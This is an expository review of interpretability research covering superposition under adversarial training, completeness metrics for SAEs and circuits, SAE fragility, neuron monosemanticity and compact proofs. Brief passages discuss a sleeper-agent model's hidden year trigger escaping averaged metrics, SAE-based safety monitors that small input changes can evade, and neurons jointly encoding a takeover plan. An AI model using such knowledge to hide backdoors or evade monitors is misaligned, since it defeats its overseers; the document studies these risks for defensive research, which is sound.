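To measure superposition, they run many inputs through the network and add up each SAE entry's activation. Entry i's share of the total is pᵢ. The entropy of these shares is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The number of effective features is F = exp(H(p)), and superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. If F/N is above 1, the layer has too few neurons for each effective feature to have its own.

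Suppose an SAE has four entries, with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.260 + 0.260, or about 1.213, so F = exp(1.213) ≈ 3.36. If the layer has two neurons, F/N is 1.68. The table compares this with two other distributions over the same four entries.

| Shares of total activation | H(p) | F | F/N with two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
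| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.213 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

All three layers use four features, but rare or weak features add little to F. In the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE entries were active on some text, but F was 5,600.

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. They measured superposition from each network's true weights, then trained an SAE on the network's activations and calculated F/N from the SAE alone, as they would have to for a real network. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.94. The weight-based measure of features per dimension did much worse when they applied it to the SAE's weights. It gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the true values were between 1 and 4.

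The correlation shows that F/N can rank toy networks by superposition, but not that its absolute values are right. When the penalty on activity was too weak, F kept growing as Bereska and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, because the SAE split single features into several. They therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with identical SAE settings. The toy networks also had no adversarial training, so this check does not show that F/N ranks robust and ordinary networks correctly.

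The formula for F does not include the features' directions, so a layer with F below N might still have overlapping features. F can also rise without any new features. A network that moved from the last row of the table to the first would more than triple its F just by using the same four features more evenly.

### More features on easy tasks, fewer on hard ones

Bereska and colleagues tested whether F falls whenever a network becomes more robust, as it should if adversarial training always reduces superposition. They used several kinds of network on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and varied the number of classes, the network size and the strength of the attacks during training.

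F often rose instead. When the networks separated only two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled F. With ten classes, F fell by up to 60%. With three, it typically rose under moderate attacks and fell under strong ones. The decreases were larger on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.

The effect also depended on network size. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with eight units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained features even when the task had ten classes.

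Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network with scarce capacity has to drop some features. This account fits the broad pattern but not every result. Some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, and the trends were statistically weaker in fully connected networks (p ≈ 0.09) than in convolutional ones (p < 0.02), for reasons the researchers don't know.

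A larger F also doesn't always mean more superposition, in the sense of too many features for too few neurons. The researchers report most of these changes relative to the ordinary network's F. If a layer with 512 neurons went from 50 effective features to 100, F would double, but F/N would rise only from about 0.1 to 0.2, and the layer would still have about five neurons for each effective feature.

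### Whether this conflicts with the ImageNet result

The rise in F on easy tasks may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's finding that robust ImageNet networks have less superposition, though the two appear to conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ResNet18 is small by modern standards, so if the two regimes are real, this combination should fall under scarcity, where adversarial training removes features. The ImageNet result would then match Bereska and colleagues' prediction.

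Their own experiments with ResNet-18 make this less certain. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut F by up to half in the early layers but raised it by up to four times in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the early layers process simple patterns that an attacker can easily exploit, while the deep layers represent more meaningful properties and can safely add more. When they reduced the network to a quarter of its width, the increase in the deep layers disappeared. ImageNet's larger number of classes might have the same effect, but they did not train networks on ImageNet.

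A network's SAE error can also fall while its F rises. A layer might have 20 features, all active in every photo with varying strengths. An SAE limited to eight entries at a time would reconstruct its activations poorly, and F would be about 20. If adversarial training turned this into a layer with 100 equally common features, only two of them active in any photo, an SAE with the same limit could reconstruct the activations well, and F would rise to 100.

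The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other. Calculating F for each layer of the robust ImageNet networks, which are already public, would test the prediction directly.

### Dropping fragile features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Elimadi, examines which features the toy networks drop. Elimadi used the same design as Gorton and Lewis and counted a feature as dropped if the length of its direction was below 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones when each feature was inactive between 78% and 90% of the time.

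Elimadi chose this narrow range because the contrast is clearest there. Both kinds of network dropped most features when features were inactive 70% of the time or less, and kept all of them when they were inactive 98% of the time or more.

To test whether the dropped features were the fragile ones, Elimadi built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 weak features at every level of sparsity. Ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels, so limited capacity cannot explain the difference.

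Elimadi's explanation is that when a network tries to reconstruct a feature that an attacker can corrupt, the attack increases the network's error. An attack on the feature has no effect if the network ignores it. Ignoring it also leaves fewer features to pack into the same space, which reduces superposition.

The exact match is less surprising given the sizes of the features. When features are inactive 90% of the time, an input has about three active strong features, each a little below 6, so its average length is a little over 9. The attack budget is 10% of that, or about 0.9. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attacker can erase or fake it with less than a quarter of the budget. Almost any network trained against such attacks should learn to ignore these features.

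Dropping a weak feature also adds very little to these networks' error, because they only have to reconstruct the input. Leaving out a feature of size 0.2 adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. A weak feature can matter much more in a classifier. For example, a classifier might lose accuracy on ordinary photos if it dropped the faint texture that always separates cats from dogs. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy version of "non-robust" is only an approximation, since Ilyas and colleagues defined the term for classifiers.

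The dropped features also had higher average interference than the kept ones, which tended to form antipodal pairs. Elimadi takes this as a second reason for the network to drop the high-interference features. However, a dropped feature has almost no weight left in the network, so its remaining direction may be a poor guide to how much interference it would have caused if kept.

This explanation links the two theories of adversarial examples, because fragile patterns in the data would determine which features a robust network gives up, and losing those features would reduce interference. But it cannot explain the cases in which Bereska and colleagues found a larger number of effective features after adversarial training. A network might drop fragile features and add a larger number of robust ones, or add protective versions of features it already has. Bereska and colleagues suggest training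 one SAE on both a robust and an ordinary network to find which features they share and which belong to only one.

### Overlapping features in language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and toy networks. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) studied a language model, GPT-2 Small, and found that robust training lowered SAE error by 2.65% and reduced the number of active features. A measure that does not use SAEs gave a consistent result.

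In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of SAE features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small language models. Strengthening one feature of a pair tended to make words related to the other more likely, and the effect was generally larger when the directions overlapped more. Training for robustness would have to change this interaction, but the study did not train models for robustness.

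Many of these unexpected pairs appeared in both models. Gong and colleagues then used text associated with the shared pairs to influence larger models from other developers, without using those models' SAEs. This worked better than random text for some kinds of features, such as locations, but not consistently for others.

If interference depended only on each model's random starting weights, the pairs would not carry over in this way. Shared training data could explain the overlap, as it does in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, where correlated features led separately trained networks to similar arrangements. If so, retraining a model from different starting weights would leave many of the same weaknesses in place. But the researchers identified the pairs with SAEs, which can themselves combine or split features. Apart from one small test on a standard benchmark, they also measured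 shifts in the next word rather than task performance. Their results are evidence that interference is partly predictable, but only indirect evidence about robustness.

### Which findings depend on the measure

Adversarial training has different effects on different measures of a network's internals, and each measure can change for reasons other than superposition.

| Measure | Effect of adversarial training | Another possible cause of the change |
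|---|---|---|
| Clarity of pixel gradients | Improves in image classifiers | The output reacts less to small pixel changes |
| Features per dimension, from the weights | Falls in toy networks | The network gives the same features shorter directions |
| SAE error with a fixed number of active entries | Falls in ImageNet ResNet18 | The activations vary in fewer ways |
| Effective features, F | Rises or falls, depending on the task and network size | The network uses the same features more evenly |

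The most consistent finding is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that a small alteration can corrupt. Elimadi's planted features show this directly, and the clearer gradients of robust image classifiers are consistent with it. SAE error was also lower in the robust versions of both an image classifier and a language model. Whether the total number of features falls depends on the task, the layer and the network size.

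Even where superposition falls, none of these studies tested whether people understand the network better as a result. Fewer features might help, because there would be less to examine. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust networks might also replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features that people can interpret. In that case, a network could become easier to interpret even as its number of features grew. Researchers could test whether robust networks are easier to understand by showing people features from matched robust and ordinary networks, without saying which is which, and asking them to predict how each network will respond to new photos.

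## How much of a model an explanation accounts for

An explanation can help people predict a network's responses only if it covers most of what the network does. Counting a network's features does not show how much of its behaviour those features account for. Researchers measure coverage in several ways and have called most of these measures "completeness", although an explanation can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

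### Attributions and concepts

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a network's output among its inputs. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black photo. If F is the network's output, the attribution of input number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

The integral averages the gradient with respect to that number as the baseline gradually changes into the input. Completeness here means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the whole change in output.

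Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, the input is (2, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). From the baseline to the input, the output rises from 0 to 6 and the gradient for the first number rises from 0 to 3. That gradient averages 1.5, so the first number's attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second number's attribution is also 3, so the two add up to the full change of 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient at the input would instead give 6 + 6 = 12, twice the actual change.

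The shares always add up to the right total, whether or not anyone understands the network. Giving all 6 to the first number would also produce the right total. The split also depends on the baseline. From a baseline of (1, 1), the output rises by 5, and the two numbers get 2 and 3 instead of equal shares.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) used the word differently in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They asked whether a short list of concepts, each a direction in a layer's activations, contains enough information to classify photos. They measured how far each photo's activations point along each concept, trained a function to turn these scores back into activations, and let the rest of the network finish the job. Concept completeness is

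(accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full network − chance accuracy).

If a cat-and-dog classifier is right 98% of the time, but 90% when it has only the scores for "pointed ears" and "whiskers", its concept completeness is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.98 − 0.50), or about 83%.

As with a probe, a high score does not show that the network uses the information. Meaningless concepts can also score well if there are enough of them. In a layer with 500 neurons, 500 random directions would almost certainly preserve all the information, so the score would be 100% even though the list explained nothing. The score is therefore informative only if the list is short and people can understand it.

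### Circuits and their backups

The usual measure for circuits is recovery, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the language model GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (the right answer is "Mary"). They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. The circuit reproduced about 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one.

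A circuit can have perfect recovery and still leave out part of the mechanism. Suppose attention head A copies the right name, and head B does so only when A is missing. A researcher who finds A might propose it as the whole circuit and leave out B.

| | Score of the full model | Score of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4 | 4 |
| Head A removed | 4 | 0 |

Recovery is 100%, but the explanation wrongly predicts that removing A will destroy the behaviour. To catch this, Wang and colleagues also tested subset completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small. In the example, it is 4 when K is head A.

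A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets and searched for bad ones instead of trying them all. They reported that their tests supported the explanation but pointed to remaining gaps. Elimadi cites research that found this kind of self-repair in language models of several families and sizes, not only GPT-2 Small.

### Reconstructed activations and the choice of baseline

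Sparse autoencoders need a different test, because they rewrite a layer's activations instead of selecting components. Barez and colleagues list loss recovery as one measure of completeness. Researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and calculate

(L_ablated − L_reconstructed) / (L_ablated − L_original),

where each L is the model's average loss on test data, and L_ablated is the loss after ablating the layer.

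Suppose a language model's loss is normally 3.2 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) and 3.4 with the reconstruction. The extra 0.2 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next word about 18% less probability. Setting the activations to zero might raise the loss to 12.0, while replacing them with their average might raise it only to 5.2.

| Ablation | Original loss | Reconstructed loss | Ablated loss | Loss recovery |
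|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3.2 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 8.6 / 8.8 = 97.7% |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 90.0% |

The SAE is the same in both rows and does the same damage, but it scores higher in the first because zero ablation damages the model more than the ablation in the second. A recovery score means little unless the reader knows which ablation was used, and scores from papers that use different ablations may not be comparable. The score can also fall below 0 if the reconstruction does more damage than the ablation.

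Averaging also hides rare failures. If the same SAE omitted a feature that matters on one input in a thousand, and this added 2 nats of loss there, the average loss would rise by only 0.002 nats, from 3.4 to 3.402. Recovery, with zero ablation as the baseline, would drop from 97.73% to 97.70%. On the rare input, though, the model would give the correct word less than a seventh of the probability it otherwise would.

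In a model like the sleeper agent, the omitted feature might be the one that detects the year 2024. Researchers could measure recovery separately on prompts that mention 2024, but only if they already suspected that the year mattered. Ruling out such failures on untested inputs would require a worst-case bound.

The original 0.2 nats is just as ambiguous. Every input might lose 0.2 nats, or one in ten might lose 2 nats while the rest lose nothing. Publishing the whole distribution of losses, or at least the largest losses in the test set, would show which.

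Barez and colleagues' second completeness measure, behavioural coverage, is the share of inputs on which ablating the explained components changes the model's performance by at least a chosen amount τ. If ablating the "pointed ears" feature changes the cat score by 0.1 or more on 940 of 1,000 cat photos, coverage is 94% at τ = 0.1. Researchers can then examine the other 60 photos, which may show hairless cats or cats facing away. But coverage can overstate how much an explanation accounts for. Ablating a network's first layer would change the score on nearly every photo, so that layer would have nearly full coverage without explaining how the network recognises cats.

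Unexplained variance, the remaining completeness measure in their framework, does not depend on the model's output. It is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that encodes brightness, with a variance of 99, and one that separates cats from dogs, with a variance of 1. A reconstruction that keeps only brightness leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but loses everything the classifier needs, while one that keeps only the other activation leaves 99% unexplained and still allows perfect classification.

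### Other properties of a good explanation

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations on five dimensions, including completeness. They argue that results are currently hard to compare because researchers use incompatible metrics, select favourable examples and often omit simple baselines.

| Dimension | What it tests | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match real effects | Correlation between a component's score and the effect of ablating it |
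| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Loss recovery |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Performance lost when researchers ablate them |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of the model's behaviour |

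Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of the model's performance with the explained components ablated to its full performance. Sufficiency is the model's performance with everything else ablated, divided by its full performance. In the example with two heads, A has a sufficiency of 4/4 = 1 and a necessity of 1 − 4/4 = 0, because B compensates when A is ablated.

Circuit researchers usually report sufficiency as recovery, so the same number can appear under causal validity in one paper and under completeness in another. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on random sets of components of the same size. This matters most for large circuits, because a random half of a model might preserve some of the behaviour too.

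Specificity compares a component's effect on the behaviour of interest with its effects on other behaviours. If ablating a component lowers performance by 3 points on choosing names and by 1 and 2 points on two control tasks, its specificity is 3/(3 + 1 + 2), or 0.5. A component that affected all three tasks equally would have a lower score.

Measures of human interpretability come closest to measuring whether people understand the model better. Explanation utility is the share of predictions about the model that people get right with an explanation, minus the share they get right without one. If the explanation raises their accuracy from 60% to 75%, its utility is 0.15. A circuit with 99% recovery could still have a utility of 0 if it had too many connections for a person to follow.

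Barez and colleagues present the framework as a starting point. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some purposes better, that thresholds such as τ may lack a theoretical basis, and that results depend on the task. Testing all five dimensions also takes many resources, especially when it involves people.

### Fewer features but not always a smaller circuit

A robust model could have fewer active features than an ordinary one without having smaller circuits, which would weaken the claim that robust models are easier to interpret. Elimadi tested this in GPT-2 Small on the same task of choosing the right name.

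Elimadi started with one public copy of the model and trained seven versions of it further, on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order. One version was trained normally. The other six also trained on inputs in which a ten-step attack had altered the numbers that represent each token. Four of the six passed a check that they were robust to more than weak, one-step attacks, and Elimadi chose the most robust for the main comparison. An attack raised that version's loss by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary version. Both still chose the right name more than 99% of the time, so a difference between their circuits would not simply reflect a difference in skill.

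Elimadi then trained an SAE on one layer of each version. At the relevant words, 1,612 features were active in the ordinary version and 1,196 in the robust one, 26% fewer. In the ordinary version, 343 features accounted for 90% of the total attribution, compared with 276 in the robust one. The robust version therefore had fewer features to inspect, but its attribution was not more concentrated, because these features made up about the same share of the active ones in both versions (21% and 23%).

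To measure circuit size, Elimadi treated the model as a graph with 32,491 edges, the connections between its components. An approximate method, which borrows the averaged gradients of Sundararajan and colleagues, estimated each edge's effect on the output. Elimadi kept the k edges with the largest estimated effects and patched the rest with their values on a prompt in which the two names had swapped places. Recovery was then

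(Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped),

where Y is the preference for the right name. Elimadi tried a fixed series of values for k and recorded the first to reach each level of recovery.

| Recovery demanded | Edges in the ordinary version | Edges in the robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

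Which version is simpler depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit has to reproduce. The ordinary version needs fewer edges at 70%, though Elimadi does not consider anything below 85% a faithful circuit. At 85% the two tie, even though one has 26% fewer active features, so counting active features is no substitute for measuring the circuit. At 95%, the ordinary version needs about half of all its edges, so the search has barely narrowed down where the behaviour happens.

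The large gaps at the bottom of the table come from fairly small differences in recovery. With 1,000 edges, the ordinary version recovers 87% and the robust one 91%. The ordinary version then improves slowly, reaching 90% at 4,000 edges and 91% at 8,000.

The robust version exceeds 95% recovery with 2,000 edges but does not stay above it, since recovery is 97% with 2,000 edges, 92% with 4,000 and 98% with 8,000. Adding edges can lower recovery because the method ranks them by the size of their effect, and some push the model towards the wrong name. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust version would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, so the robust version's advantage would fall from eightfold to twofold. The advantage at 90% remains under this stricter rule.

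The robust versions' advantage at high recovery also appeared elsewhere. All four that passed the check needed at most 2,000 edges to reach 90% recovery. Elimadi trained another pair on a different collection of web text, and at 90% the robust version needed 1,000 edges and the ordinary one 4,000. At 70%, the robust version needed 512 edges and the ordinary one 1,000, which reverses the original result. The ordinary version's lead at low recovery in the original comparison may therefore be due to chance.

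These results generalise only so far, because GPT-2 Small has only 124 million weights and the versions were equally good at only one task, choosing names. On a second task, choosing a later year, the robust version also had a smaller circuit at 95% recovery, but it performed clearly worse, so its circuit may have been smaller only because there was less behaviour to explain.

The series of edge counts is also coarse. A result of 1,000 means only that the true number is between 513 and 1,000, and with a result of 16,000 the true number could be anything above 8,000. Elimadi measured each circuit once, on 200 prompts, and did not measure how much circuit size varies between ordinary versions trained from different seeds.

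The results also don't show that the large circuits include every backup component. Elimadi looked for backups only in circuits of 10 to 14 components, whose recovery was far below 85%.

### When a small change alters the explanation

Researchers usually measure recovery on ordinary inputs, so a high score does not show that the explanation holds up when somebody tampers with the input. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small changes to a language model's input could alter the concepts an SAE detected. In most of the scenarios, tiny changes did so without notably affecting the model's own activations.

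Here the explanation is fragile even though the model is stable, which is the reverse of the usual adversarial example. A robust model therefore does not guarantee robust explanations.

One plausible reason is that SAEs have sharp cut-offs. In Elimadi's SAE for the ordinary version, an entry registers only if its strength exceeds 0.785, so a rise from 0.78 to 0.79 would turn it on. If two entries have similar directions, a slight change could turn one off and the other on while the reconstruction stayed almost the same. Recovery would hardly change, but the explanation of a photo might switch from "floppy ears" to "long fur".

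Li and colleagues conclude that SAE readings may be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight without further processing to remove noise. A safety monitor based on one SAE feature could miss its target even though the model had processed the input normally. This is a serious problem when someone has a reason to evade the monitor, but it matters less in exploratory research on ordinary text, where nobody is choosing inputs to distort the SAE's readings.

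Adversarial training might make SAE readings steadier, since a robust model's activations change less when the input changes. But if the cut-offs cause the fragility, steadier activations would help only partly. Elimadi's pairs of models would be good for testing this, because they differ in robustness but have SAEs with identical settings.

### Different features from the same model

An explanation can also change even if the model and input stay the same. SAE training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary of features. Elimadi cites a 2026 study by Paulo and Belrose which found that SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features.

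To quantify this, Barez and colleagues suggest training several SAEs with different seeds and averaging the agreement over every pair of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose measure agreement by matching each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. For example, if two SAEs with three features each have matches with similarities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30, the average is 0.74. These SAEs share two features, and each has one that the other lacks.

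Two dictionaries could both have a loss recovery of 97% and still disagree in this way, so a researcher cannot use recovery to determine which of them, if either, contains the features the model uses. Agreement doesn't prove that a feature is real either, since every SAE of the same design might make the same mistake.

In Elimadi's results, the robust version had between 1,162 and 1,196 active features on the naming task across three seeds, while the ordinary version had between 1,556 and 1,634. The robust version's lower count is therefore stable, even if the individual features change from seed to seed.

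A second measurement was much less stable. Elimadi removed the 100 most important features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's next-word predictions.

| SAE seed | Average shift in the ordinary version (thousandths of a nat) | Average shift in the robust version (thousandths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 43 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
| 44 | 10.9 | 7.2 |

For the ordinary version, the highest average across seeds was twice the lowest, although the model had not changed. A researcher who used only seed 42 would have concluded that removing features disturbs the robust version more than the ordinary one, but using either of the other two seeds alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

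### Neurons with one main meaning

Individual neurons don't depend on an SAE's random seed, because they are part of the model itself. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that impression in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean".

The essay reinterprets a well-known neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

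Cammarata then used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. The Hindustan Times reports his estimate that about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

With a sample of 500, random error is about 4 percentage points either way, much less than the uncertainty about what counts as one main meaning.

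The rise from 1.7% to 70% is mostly a comparison between two different measures. In the earlier project, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron, and the researchers scored how well it accounted for the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% probably comes from a lower threshold. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total.

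A neuron could pass the new test and fail the old one. Suppose "pointed shapes" describes nearly all the photos that activate a neuron strongly, but its weaker responses follow no obvious pattern and make up 60% of the variance in its activation. The neuron has one main meaning, but the explanation accounts for less than half of its variance.

The essay's estimate for a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, is higher still. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's figures, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole appears to mean either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, so these are not percentages of neurons. thezvi considers the work a solid contribution but warns that the earlier 1.7% figure and the 90% figure are not directly comparable.

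Cammarata defines "one meaning" broadly. He argues that a neuron can develop related responses during training, and gives the example of one that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final responses might reasonably call it polysemantic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He said the work was interesting but "not a significant update" to the overall picture. IBTimes UK also reports that Cammarata calls the audit of language models preliminary and has yet to publish a technical companion paper.

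Independent evidence supports part of the case for studying neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, and used this to trace circuits through individual neurons. This suggests that neurons can be practical units for describing a circuit, although it does not show that each neuron has one meaning.

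Nanda also objects that even correct descriptions of every neuron might not fully describe the model. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Accurate descriptions of the two neurons would not mention the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger combinations, so nobody could inspect them all by hand. If a dangerous combination were rare enough, it would have almost no effect on an average recovery score.

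Cammarata gives a partial answer in his essay. He argues that each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it, so understanding accumulates, and explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining one part. If he is right, descriptions of the neurons in one layer should let researchers predict how neurons in the next will respond, including to new combinations. Testing those predictions on rare combinations would bear on Nanda's objection more directly than raising the share of neurons with one main meaning from 70% to 90%.

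## When an explanation yields a guarantee

A proof about a model can cover rare inputs that nobody has tested. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, but most models have far too many. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether an explanation of a model's weights could shorten such a proof.

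### What a compact proof contains

A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy with less computation than checking every input. It consists of a program that takes the model's weights and outputs a number b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The bound therefore holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the model. A poor explanation only makes b lower, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess explanations that researchers found by other means.

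A program that always outputs 0 is very short, but its bound is useless. A program that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. An explanation helps if it allows a bound well above 0 with a small fraction of that compute.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The task has only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could check them all and compare each bound with the true accuracy.

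The head gives each number a share of its attention and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to those shares. On average, increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.44, so the largest number usually gets the highest output score. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and the same is true of a direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

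The first shortcut uses how attention combines the numbers. Suppose the input is (3, 17, 42, 20). A wrong answer beats 42 only if a certain sum, with one term for each number, is positive. If order has no effect, the sum for (3, 17, 42, 20) is the average of the sums for (3, 3, 42, 20) and (17, 17, 42, 20). If the model is right on both, both sums are negative, so their average is negative and the model must also be right on (3, 17, 42, 20).

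The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Because order has a slight effect, the proof assumes the worst order for each input. This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, and the program saves more work by reusing intermediate results. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

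Shorter proofs cannot check every combination of three numbers, so they rely more on the explanation. When 42 is the largest number, for example, a proof might group all numbers up to 37 and assume that each has the most harmful effect of any number in the group. This assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly, because 42 gets about 480 times as much attention as 37. The proof counts inputs that contain 38, 39, 40 or 41 as errors, unless it handles them separately with a smaller gap below 42.

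Another shortcut replaces the table of attention scores with its main pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. By a standard measure, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
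| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Also use a cheaper bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |

The researchers tried 102 strategies in all, 100 of which count as shorter than the cubic proof because the computation they require grows more slowly with the range of numbers. In models this small, the approximation in the fourth row does not yet reduce the computation.

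The savings in computation are much larger on longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the cubic proof gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes. Checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues measured how much of the explanation a proof used by counting its unexplained dimensions, roughly the number of values it had to take from the model case by case. The proof that checked every input had about 2³⁰, the cubic proof had 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs had 2¹² or 2¹³. Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter, but their bounds were generally weaker because the explanation simplifies what the model does.

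A more accurate explanation still helps. When the researchers applied the same strategy to different models, the bound tended to be higher when the main pattern accounted for a larger share of the attention scores. For the strategy with the clearest trend, that share explained about 41% of the variation in the bound between models.

Even the cubic proof cannot rule out rare failures. Its bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although a typical model gets only about 13,000 wrong. If someone trained the model to fail on one input in 100,000, all 168 of those inputs could be among those without a guarantee. The proof would narrow the search for them by a factor of about 20.

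### Why unexplained error counts at its worst

In these transformers, setting the effect of order on the attention scores to zero left accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%, so an explanation judged by average recovery can safely ignore order. A proof has to allow for the possibility that, on some inputs, the small effects of order all favour the wrong answer. It therefore has to give the unexplained part whatever values would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

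Bounding each part of a model separately can make this worst case far too pessimistic. Suppose one part changes the right answer's lead by +5 or −5, depending on the last number, and another part always makes the opposite change. The total change is always 0, but a proof that bounds each part alone has to allow for −5 from both, or −10 in total. Using the fact that both parts depend on the same number removes the problem. A technique that uses this kind of knowledge raised the average bound of the third proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

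Errors can also compound when a model multiplies matrices. The attention scores are the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated the main patterns in each matrix from the remainder and asked how much the remainders could change the difference between two scores. In one model, the largest possible change was 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the remainders are too small to make the model attend more to 41 than to 42.

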